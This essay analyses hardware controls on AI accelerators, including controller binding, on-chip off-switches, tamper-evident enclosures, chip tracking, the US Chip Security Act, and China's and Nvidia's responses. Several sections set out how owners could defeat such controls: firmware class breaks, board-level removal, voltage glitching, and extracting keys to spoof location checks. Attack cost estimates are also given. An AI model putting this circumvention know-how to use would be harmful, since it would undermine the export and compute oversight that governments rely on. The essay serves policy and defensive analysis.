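The first job resembles binding, and Nvidia's signature check apparently worked as designed. In March 2021 it accepted a driver that came from Nvidia but did not enforce the mining limit, because a signature proves only who released the software. The maker of a governing device could make the same mistake, and if accelerators accepted the faulty release, every operator who kept a copy could go on using it. Nvidia's revised cards show that a maker can block a bad release, but only on chips that have not yet reached their owners or that still take updates.

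The limiter seems to have failed at the second job. This is partly a guess, because NiceHash did not explain how its unlock worked. But owners did not need a leaked or altered driver to use it, and Tom's Hardware noted that they could stay on Nvidia's current drivers.

Ethereum mining was easier to detect than most workloads. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that it consists almost entirely of random memory access, which makes it simple to tell apart from games and most other computing. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else. Even so, developers of mining programs found ways to avoid detection more often, and they could tell from the hash rate whether a change had helped. Billy Tallis had predicted the problem in a comment on Smith and Cutress's article. He wrote that hardware can easily measure whether a processor is running too fast,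 but that working out what a piece of software is trying to accomplish is "an entirely different kind of problem".

A key held in silicon avoids that problem, because the chip only has to check whether a signature or response is correct. AMD's fused processors either start or don't, so an attacker who gets halfway gains nothing. An accelerator that checked only whether its controller was present would have the same advantage. But if the controller also had to detect whether the accelerator was training a forbidden model, its task would be harder than Nvidia's, since permitted and forbidden AI work can look much more alike than mining and games do.

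The comparison between the two designs is imperfect, though, because unlocking a used AMD processor is worth little, while removing the mining limit from a card brought in money every month.

### Gamers, miners and prices

Many gamers liked the limit. One reader quoted by Sophos wrote, "Good on Nvidia!" Others complained that they used the same card for games and for mining, and one asked why the limit didn't violate antitrust law. Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limit. Miners had sold off used cards after an earlier boom ended in 2018, which hurt sales of new ones, and they can't resell a mining-only card as a cheap gaming card.

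Miners dismissed the limit. Notebookcheck quotes one who felt it "was pointless" and another who bought limited cards because scalpers had taken everything else. NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all". These people had an interest in saying so, but some had also bought the cards. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA’s Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say* mentions a miner with about 95 graphics cards, some of them limited. In a shortage, a slower card was still worth having. Nvidia also had little success moving miners to its mining-only cards, whose sales fell to $105 million in July to September 2021 from $266 million in the previous quarter.

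Wuebbling had promised "more GeForce cards at better prices" in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The best evidence that the limit helped is the eBay price data in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). In early June 2021, just after limited versions of three older models arrived, average prices of those models were 8.5% to 12.6% lower than in mid-May. Over the same period, the price of the RTX 3090, which Nvidia never limited, fell only 4.4%, and price changes for AMD's cards ranged from a 1.3% rise to an 8.1% fall.

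The limit may have lowered prices by a few percentage points, but its effect is hard to isolate because mining profits were falling in the same weeks and Nvidia had just launched two new models. The averages also mix limited and unlimited cards, so adding cards that miners value less would lower the average even if the price of each type of card stayed the same. Gamers were still paying 2.6 to 3.1 times the list price for the three models. TechSpot (2021) reported more shipments of limited RTX 3060 Ti cards that August, including some cheaper ones.

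Kress said that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners, so it is difficult to say how much the limit changed that share. The price of Ethereum probably mattered more than the limit. Tom's Hardware found that eBay prices closely followed potential mining profits. Card prices were already falling fast when NiceHash removed the limit in May 2022, and the unlock does not seem to have reversed the trend. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) attributes the fall to the collapse of cryptocurrency prices and then the Merge, after which miners sold their used cards cheaply to gamers.

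## What binding an AI accelerator to a controller would take

A car maker that fits an immobilizer also controls the software in the engine's computer, so from its first day the car won't start with the wrong key. Accelerators already in data centres don't check for a governing controller, so binding an accelerator to one would require changing the accelerator's firmware, sealing the two together, or designing a check into future chips.

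### Three places to add a controller

Petrie and Aarne call their governing device a "guarantee processor" and describe three ways to add one to existing servers.

| Where the device goes | What it could observe | How an owner could remove it today |
|---|---|---|
| A spare expansion slot | The accelerator's memory | Unplug it |
| In place of the network card | Traffic between servers, and perhaps memory | Fit an ordinary network card |
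| In place of the management module, which carries the BMC | Power use, and perhaps memory | Fit an ordinary module |

Putting a device in a spare drive slot is the least disruptive option. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that links 72 accelerators, has eight drive slots in each tray, and some may be empty. Nvidia lets other makers' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, but its current confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data, blocks this. A sophisticated owner might also falsify the readings on their way to the device.

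Petrie and Aarne find the network card more promising because the data that servers exchange has to pass through it. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems, so changing suppliers is practical. Governing cards could encrypt everything they send and share the keys only with other approved cards. A server with an ordinary card could then not exchange data with governed servers, so an owner would have to free a whole cluster from governance to gain much.

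However, accelerators in the same server or rack communicate over separate, much faster links. On Nvidia's H100, these links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. The card would miss any work small enough to stay inside one rack unless it also read the accelerators' memory.

The management module is the easiest of the three to replace, since the accelerators' speed hardly depends on it. But it is off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

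### Firmware that refuses

The chip maker could add the refusal to accelerators it has already sold. Nobody else can do this without help, because the accelerators accept only firmware with the maker's signature. It would work roughly like this:

1. The maker writes firmware that contains a way to recognize a genuine controller and a routine that challenges it.
2. The maker signs the firmware, so the accelerator accepts it.
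3. Installing it raises a version number in the accelerator's protected memory. From then on, the accelerator rejects older firmware.
4. At power-on and at intervals afterwards, the accelerator challenges its controller. If the response is wrong or missing, it slows down or stops.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a similar update that would make chips require expiring licences. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had firmware verification, protection against reverting to old versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. A controller check would need the same features, which are fairly common.

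The owner still has to install the update, and the protection against old versions starts only after that. A similar gap kept Nvidia's faulty mining driver in use. However, an H100 can issue a signed report of the firmware it is running, so a regulator could request the report to find out who had not updated.

Physical attacks are harder to defend against. According to Ansari, the H100's security features were designed for cloud customers who share hardware, and they do not protect the chip itself against someone who has physical possession of it.

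### Sealing the two together

An enclosure needs less help from the chip maker. The accelerator would still run without the controller, but the owner can't reach the connection between them without leaving traces or triggering a response.

Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose walls contain a fine conductive mesh. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts or drills it, and a battery would keep the sensors working with the power off. If they detect a change, the enclosure could discharge capacitors into the accelerator and destroy it. This design suits existing accelerators because it needs no change to the silicon.

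The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Air could pass through a metal foam with no straight path for a tool, or liquid could circulate inside and release its heat at the enclosure wall. The only products with the top US government rating for protecting cryptographic modules are four devices from IBM and Private Machines. Their designs would need adapting to an accelerator's size and heat. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

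False alarms would also destroy working accelerators. If 0.1% of the enclosures in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators self-destructed by mistake each year, and each accelerator cost $30,000, the operator would lose 100 accelerators worth $3 million annually. These figures are illustrative, but an operator would want to know the real ones before agreeing to put a self-destruct mechanism in every server.

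### Circuits inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the on-chip alternative in detail. The design puts thousands of security blocks on the chip, each of which controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic and keeps a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

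Each block sends a random challenge through the owner to whoever authorizes use, and accepts only a licence signed for that challenge. The blocks store only a public key, so they hold no secret to extract. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers this budget tight because smartcard makers have found that protection against voltage disturbances and leaked signals takes up a lot of space. But even blocks four times as large would use only about 2% of the transistors, so the objection seems to be more about design effort than space on the chip.

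A licence could also solve the problem of the missing controller. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors renew licences only after receiving evidence that the accelerator has followed the rules. If that evidence had to come from the controller, an owner who unplugged the controller could use the accelerator only until the current licence expired. The accelerator would not need to recognize the controller. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a softer penalty. As Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance.

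The requests could be a problem in data centres that operators keep off the internet. Each round would send out about 10 kilobytes per chip, and the operator would have to trust that no secrets were hidden in the numbers.

| Approach | Time to a working version | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware check | Perhaps a year, on chips with the right features | As long as owners take to install it |
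| Added controller and enclosure | No firm estimate; Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale use by 2027 | As long as it takes to visit every server |
| Circuits inside the chip | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones |

If a chip maker had started designing the circuits in December 2026, the last row implies that protected chips would displace the others in frontier AI development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. CNAS, cited by Ansari, estimates 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years of deployment, which from the same start would take until mid-2032 at the earliest. Firmware is much quicker, but it relies on whatever physical protection the chips already have. Petrie recommends starting with firmware and moving to hardware later, which makes sense if the firmware doesn't become a reason not to do the hardware version.

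### Chips bound to each other

RAND's paper also proposed binding accelerators to one another. In a "fixed set", each chip communicates at high speed only with a listed group of chips, called a pod. Communication outside the pod is so slow that an owner can't easily combine many pods to train a large model. This design limits what each chip can do and doesn't need a separate controller.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and limit their number. The cap is more flexible because a regulator could raise or lower the limit, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

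An owner could also get around a limit on communication by defeating the lock on only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if the owner splits training between pods, a few compromised devices could carry the combined results from one pod to another.

Slow links may not prevent all such training either. One proposal, from a US government request for comment, would limit links outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Developers have trained a 10-billion-parameter model across continents, exchanging results once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of that model is 20 gigabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send at the proposed limit. A trillion-parameter model would take 33 minutes, nearly the whole interval. The limit would therefore hinder training of the largest models much more than that of smaller ones, at least until developers learn to compress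 what they send or send it less often. An owner might also spread the transfer over many chips if the limit applied to each chip separately.

### Repair in a large cluster

Large AI clusters have failures every day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them related to hardware. The paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

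In most of these interruptions, no part is replaced. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46% of maintenance tickets were for software faults and 41% for hardware. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that technicians at Google can fix many faults by removing a component and reconnecting it.

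Figures for replacements are harder to find. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on 128 older GPUs over a year. Of 58 incidents, only eight required a replacement: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about four network cards replaced a day, but two events in an old cluster are weak evidence. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server, and each server has eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day.

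None of these counts lists management controllers separately, and *DumpsterCluster* did not replace one. Putting the governing functions on the accelerator's own management processor would not necessarily be more reliable. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that the GPU System Processor, which Petrie and Aarne list as a possible location for these functions, was the most failure-prone hardware component in the GPUs it studied.

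A reasonable planning figure for 100,000 accelerators might therefore be 5 to 20 re-pairings a day, which would be manageable if each took a few minutes. Google's repair process shows why there could be more. A machine has over 100 replaceable units, and technicians test it for many hours, try a repair and test again until it passes. If they swap a controller to check whether it caused the fault, and it didn't, they may need two re-pairings. A design that records each pairing in one-time fuses would soon run out of them.

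Waiting for approval would keep only a small share of accelerators out of use. At 20 re-pairings a day, each idling eight accelerators for a full day, 160 accelerators would be out of use at any moment, or 0.16% of the cluster. A week's wait would raise this to 1.1%. By comparison, *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that an average of 3.83% of the eight-GPU servers in a 2,880-GPU cluster were faulty at any given time. Operators already wait for outsiders during repairs. In the cluster of about 2,000 accelerators that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time.

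The delay is tolerable only if the rest of the job can continue. Large clusters keep spare servers to replace failed ones, and those spares would need to be paired in advance. For a fixed set, the pod's list would have to include the spares from the start, or somebody would need a secure way to change it later. O'Gara and colleagues call replacement a particular challenge for fixed sets and leave open whether such an update is possible. If the list were permanent, like the server maker's key in a Dell-locked AMD processor, each failure would leave fewer working chips on it.

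Sealed enclosures make this worse. A 72-GPU rack holds as many GPUs as nine servers. If faults are independent and mostly in the GPUs, the 3.83% figure implies that about 30% of sealed racks would contain a faulty GPU at any time (1 − (1 − 0.0383)<sup>9</sup>). Some faults would clear with a restart, but the rest would accumulate because nobody may open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators inside. Spares are easier to use in the NVL72, where all chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where the network has to route around a failed chip.

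Frequent re-pairing also gives an owner opportunities to cheat. For example, an owner could extract the key from one controller and then ask to pair 1,000 accelerators with it. The service would have to limit how many accelerators each controller can serve and cancel the old controller's key after every replacement. It should also compare the number of requests with normal failure rates, so that an operator reporting three times as many failed controllers as others would stand out. A similar check might have exposed the dealership behind the Jeep thefts.

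### The repair shops of Shenzhen

People who already take apart advanced accelerators without the maker's help would be well placed to test a binding. US export rules bar the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and the chips that get there anyway have no official repair service. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms, mainly in Shenzhen, were repairing them. One firm, which had long repaired gaming graphics cards, was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Repairs typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per chip.

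At those prices, 500 repairs would bring in $0.7 million to $1.4 million a month. A firm of that size could afford some research of its own if customers wanted a lock removed, and it has the staff, spare parts and equipment to test the result.

The repairs show that skilled work on the boards around the chip is an ordinary commercial service, with a price and a monthly capacity. These firms could easily remove or replace a controller held in place only by a connector or solder. The repairs don't show that anyone can defeat a binding, because a faulty accelerator with its original firmware would not be expected to block repairs, and replacing a memory chip or power component doesn't require a secret key. The work also doesn't involve editing circuits inside the silicon, which embedded off-switches are meant to force an attacker to do.

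*DumpsterCluster* describes a milder case in which operators ran second-hand GPUs reliably for a year, but it warns that organizations without the vendor's support have to develop their own skills in diagnosis and repair. A chip maker that withdraws support from owners who refuse a binding therefore places a real burden on them, though many could manage it.

### The cost of defeating a binding

If an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* to apply to each accelerator, spreading *F* over *N* accelerators gives

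average cost of defeat = *F* / *N* + *m*

An owner who only wants to make money will consider the attack if this is less than *V*, the value that removing the lock adds to an accelerator. *V* is usually much less than the accelerator's price, because a governed accelerator can still do permitted work. *V* also can't exceed the extra cost of getting an ungoverned accelerator some other way, such as from a smuggler or another maker.

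All figures in the next table are illustrative. The first attack is a class break, such as a firmware flaw that costs $5 million to find and $50 per accelerator to use. The second is physical work on each board, which costs $500,000 to develop and $4,000 per accelerator to carry out, somewhat more than a repair in Shenzhen costs. The third is editing thousands of circuits inside each chip.

| Accelerators freed | Class break (*F* = $5 million, *m* = $50) | Board work (*F* = $500,000, *m* = $4,000) | Editing the chip (*F* = $5 million, *m* = $50,000) |
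|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,050 | $9,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,050 | $4,500 | $55,000 |
| 10,000 | $550 | $4,050 | $50,500 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $4,005 | $50,050 |

If *V* is $10,000, the class break pays for itself at about 500 accelerators and the board work at 84. Editing the chip never pays for itself. Above about 1,140 accelerators the class break is cheaper than the board work, so a large owner would look for a flaw in the firmware first. At 500 accelerators a month, one firm doing the board work would need 20 months to free 10,000 and almost 17 years to free 100,000.

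An enclosure that destroys the accelerator changes the sum. If a fraction *q* of attempts ends that way, and a governed accelerator is worth *P*, the expected gain from each attempt is

gain = (1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *P* − *m*

With *V* at $10,000, *P* at $30,000 and *m* at $4,000, the gain falls to zero when *q* reaches 15%. An enclosure that destroyed the accelerator in about one attempt in seven would therefore be enough to stop an owner who was only after the money. The enclosure would do nothing against the class break, which doesn't require opening it.

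For owners who want a particular AI capability more than cheaper computing, the total cost matters more than the average. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after somebody first demonstrates it, which steadily increases the number of actors who find it worth acquiring. Using the table's figures, if better algorithms cut the number of accelerators needed from 10,000 to 1,000, the total cost of the board work would fall from $40.5 million to $4.5 million, while the cost of the class break would fall only from $5.5 million to $5.05 million. Requiring work on each unit is therefore a good defence against large projects but a weaker one against smaller projects.

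### Three kinds of opponent

Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers, which correspond roughly to different values of *F* and *m*.

The first tier is commercial companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Ansari expects them to rely mostly on logical attacks, such as altering poorly protected firmware or disguising their work, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can stop them. This seems right for circuits inside the chip, but it is too optimistic for an added controller. The Shenzhen firms already sell board-level work to commercial customers, so a company wouldn't need hardware skills of its own.

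The second tier is well-funded groups operating where the authorities leave them alone. They could use commercial tools to disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a licence, or to work out a key from its power consumption. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly addresses this kind of opponent, a secret project with $1 billion that wants to free at least 10,000 chips. Freeing only 10,000 chips with that budget would cost $100,000 each, which is probably more than the chips are worth. A project that found a class break could spread the same money over a million chips, at $1,000 each.

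The third tier is states, whose laboratories can edit circuits and read out a chip's contents. Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more that a state could insert a back door during design, packaging or manufacture. The cost *m* would then be close to zero, because every chip in the production run would arrive already compromised. An added controller has its own supply chain, where a state could also insert a back door. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result, so that one compromised supplier could not decide the outcome.

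Ansari therefore thinks that governing hardware need not be unbreakable, but should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This is practical because inspectors need to examine only a sample of the accelerators. If an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of them, inspectors who examine *n* at random will find at least one that was tampered with, with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *f* is 5%, examining 60 gives a 95% chance of detection, and when *f* is 1%, it takes about 300. The formula assumes that inspectors can recognize a tampered enclosure and that the owner has shown them every accelerator, so inspections would not detect tampering in a data centre that a state kept secret.

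## The political fight over locks and tracking in AI chips

No government yet requires an AI accelerator to stop working without a governing device. The political argument has mostly been about a weaker control, location tracking. The United States wants to keep its best chips out of China, but smugglers continue to get them in. Buyers and foreign governments often react to location tracking as if it were a lock, so it helps to distinguish three controls.

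Location reporting tells the maker or a regulator where a chip is, but the chip runs wherever it is. Remote disabling stops the chip through a command or an expired licence, and binding stops it when its controller is missing.

If an owner disconnects a data centre from the internet, location reports stop but the chips keep working, and a remote shutdown command never reaches them. A chip that needs a licence stops when the licence runs out, while a chip bound to a controller keeps working as long as the controller is attached.

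In spring 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed chips during his career as a physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper export licence. The bill that followed required only tracking.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. It would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. The bill's original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), left stronger controls for the Commerce Department to study. The department was to examine ways of checking what work a chip was doing, and ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them.

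The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had become more urgent a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

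The committee's version says a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not involve the chip at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) counts about four options, including periodic inspections of the buyer's data centre and location checks by "ping", in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Commerce would decide which of them an exporter must use, and its choice would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip.

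Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose this requirement and write a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell the department's export control bureau whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, and whenever they had evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or fake the mechanism. They would get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. A broken tracker would therefore lead to an inquiry, whereas a broken sensor disabled iPhones in the Error 53 case.

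Huizenga offered a softer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows diversion | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's recommendations to Congress |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
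| Reporting of tampering | Required | Required | Left to Commerce |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If the study favours a mechanism | Commerce must require it within two more years | Commerce may require it within two more years | Commerce may require it within two more years |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, chips might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and a stronger one might not arrive until about December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants faster action, blames lobbying for the longer deadlines. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Her objection is fair, and Commerce could fix the problem in the rule without new legislation.

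Under Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, nothing in the law directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Binding a chip to a controller would also hinder its functioning, so the law would not direct Commerce to require that either. However, the amendment does not forbid Commerce to require it. It lets Commerce require whatever stronger mechanisms its study identifies as appropriate, and a future administration might argue that these include a lock.

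The study would be useful to anyone designing governing hardware, because Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale, and that cost determines whether a circumvention market appears. The amendment also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported AI chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. It would also help inspectors notice accelerators that an owner had not declared.

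### In the defence bill

The Chip Security Act never got its own vote on the House floor. Its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By November 2026 the act was one of three chip measures under consideration for the bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

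Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose agreement the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. Of the other two measures, one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making machines (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

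Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. According to Faisal's summary, the chip security part requires Commerce to mandate "location tracking or inventory monitoring", a description that fits both the March and June versions. The differences between those versions matter a lot for stronger controls, because one makes tamper reporting compulsory and the other makes it optional.

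### China and the H20

China reacted to the bill long before it was close to passing. The H20 is a weakened accelerator that Nvidia designed mainly for Chinese customers, to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

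The regulator does not seem to have published evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia denied it. But a proposal in Congress was enough to raise the suspicion, and a chip maker can't easily prove that a function is absent from a design with tens of billions of transistors. It didn't help that in August, anonymous sources told Reuters that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*. A tracker in a packing crate is very different from one in a chip, but the difference might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

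Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop making it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

Fear of backdoors explains only part of the collapse. American policy had changed twice in four months, so Chinese companies could not count on supply. The Chinese government also wanted them to buy domestic chips, and an allegation about security gave it a respectable reason to push them. Chinese AI companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's hardware despite this pressure, since smugglers were still bringing better Nvidia chips into China and repair shops in Shenzhen were busy keeping them running.

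Still, the episode is probably the best available evidence of how a rival state would react to a lock whose key another state holds. China treated a possible location check and a possible off-switch as parts of the same threat. Its worry about the off-switch was plausible, since the harvesters from Melitopol had been locked remotely. If the United States said that a controller only measured compliance with an AI agreement, that assurance would meet the same suspicion, and the buyer's engineers would have good reason to take the controller apart.

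Sharing the key among governments is one answer, but its effect depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If a licence needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either government could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each government could exempt its own chips from the rules. If five governments held keys and a licence needed any three signatures, it would take three refusals to stop a country's chips, and a country that wanted to escape the rules would need two others to sign with it. Three governments acting together could still control the licences. Governments would also have to trust the hardware that checked the signatures, which for now would probably come from an American company.

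### Nvidia changes its position

In August 2025, less than a week after the summons, Nvidia published its fullest statement on the subject, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which does not mention China. Nvidia argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a single point of failure that hackers would find, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping "a remote control for the parking brake".

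Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it would have kept spare keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The best-known one, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. This supports Nvidia's claim that such schemes are fragile, but it is better evidence that owners will get around a lock than that criminals will take it over.

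Nvidia also took a harder line on locks in the statement than it had in its own products. Four years earlier, it had sold graphics cards with a cryptocurrency mining limit and boasted that owners could not remove it. The limit was set at the factory and was not a remote off-switch, but it was beyond the user's control, which was one of Nvidia's objections in the statement. Nvidia did approve of monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

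That December, Nvidia announced such software, which it later called Fleet Intelligence. Customers could install it to monitor the temperature, power use, condition and location of their GPUs. But operators had to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. PC Guide reported that Nvidia again stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

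The software does not use GPS. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, it relies on the confidential computing features of the GPU. The location comes from timing how long the chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

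A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. The keyless cars that thieves started by relaying the key's signal had no such check on distance. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

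In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's staff had responded to the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment, so the account rests on the word of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

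On 30 November Nvidia took a partial step voluntarily, announcing that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by Commerce's export control bureau, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites, and the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*. This was a small start, because Nvidia sells millions of such GPUs a year.

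In sixteen months Nvidia had moved from optional software to software that some customers must run. The company can say it has kept its promise about kill switches, since a GPU works without the program. But the program won't stop a determined smuggler, who can leave it uninstalled. Nvidia can use it to learn that a cloud company's chips are missing, and can then refuse to sell that company more.

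Three days later Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose Banks's earlier chip bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three months earlier, Nvidia, one of its members, had announced software that could locate GPUs.

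The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because Fleet Intelligence locates the chips of customers who have agreed to install it, while the Act is aimed at people who want to hide their chips. A method can work for willing customers and still be untested against evaders. But this objection applies much less to inspections and signed declarations, which the committee's text also allows. The industry's case was strongest against the original bill, which required location verification on every exported chip within six months.

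Supporters mostly answer that smuggling is already happening. FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, urged committee members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to back the bill because Chinese buyers had repeatedly obtained chips despite the controls. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. An inspector who visited the approved buyer would presumably have noticed that it was not running a data centre. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

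The bill would also require Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a company that accepted tracking might be able to sell to more countries.

The cost to industry is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts Commerce's extra spending at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten staff. The office also expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which budget law treats a mandate as expensive. But that estimate covers only companies that must answer Commerce's requests for information. Budget law does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate, so the estimate leaves out the cost of tracking.

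### The missing owners

The sides in this dispute are almost the reverse of those over phones and tractors. Apple and Deere built the locks and defended them, while owners and repairers objected. With AI chips, politicians want the control and Nvidia, the leading maker, has resisted it, partly by citing its customers' interests. A farmer could use Nvidia's parking-brake comparison to complain about Deere.

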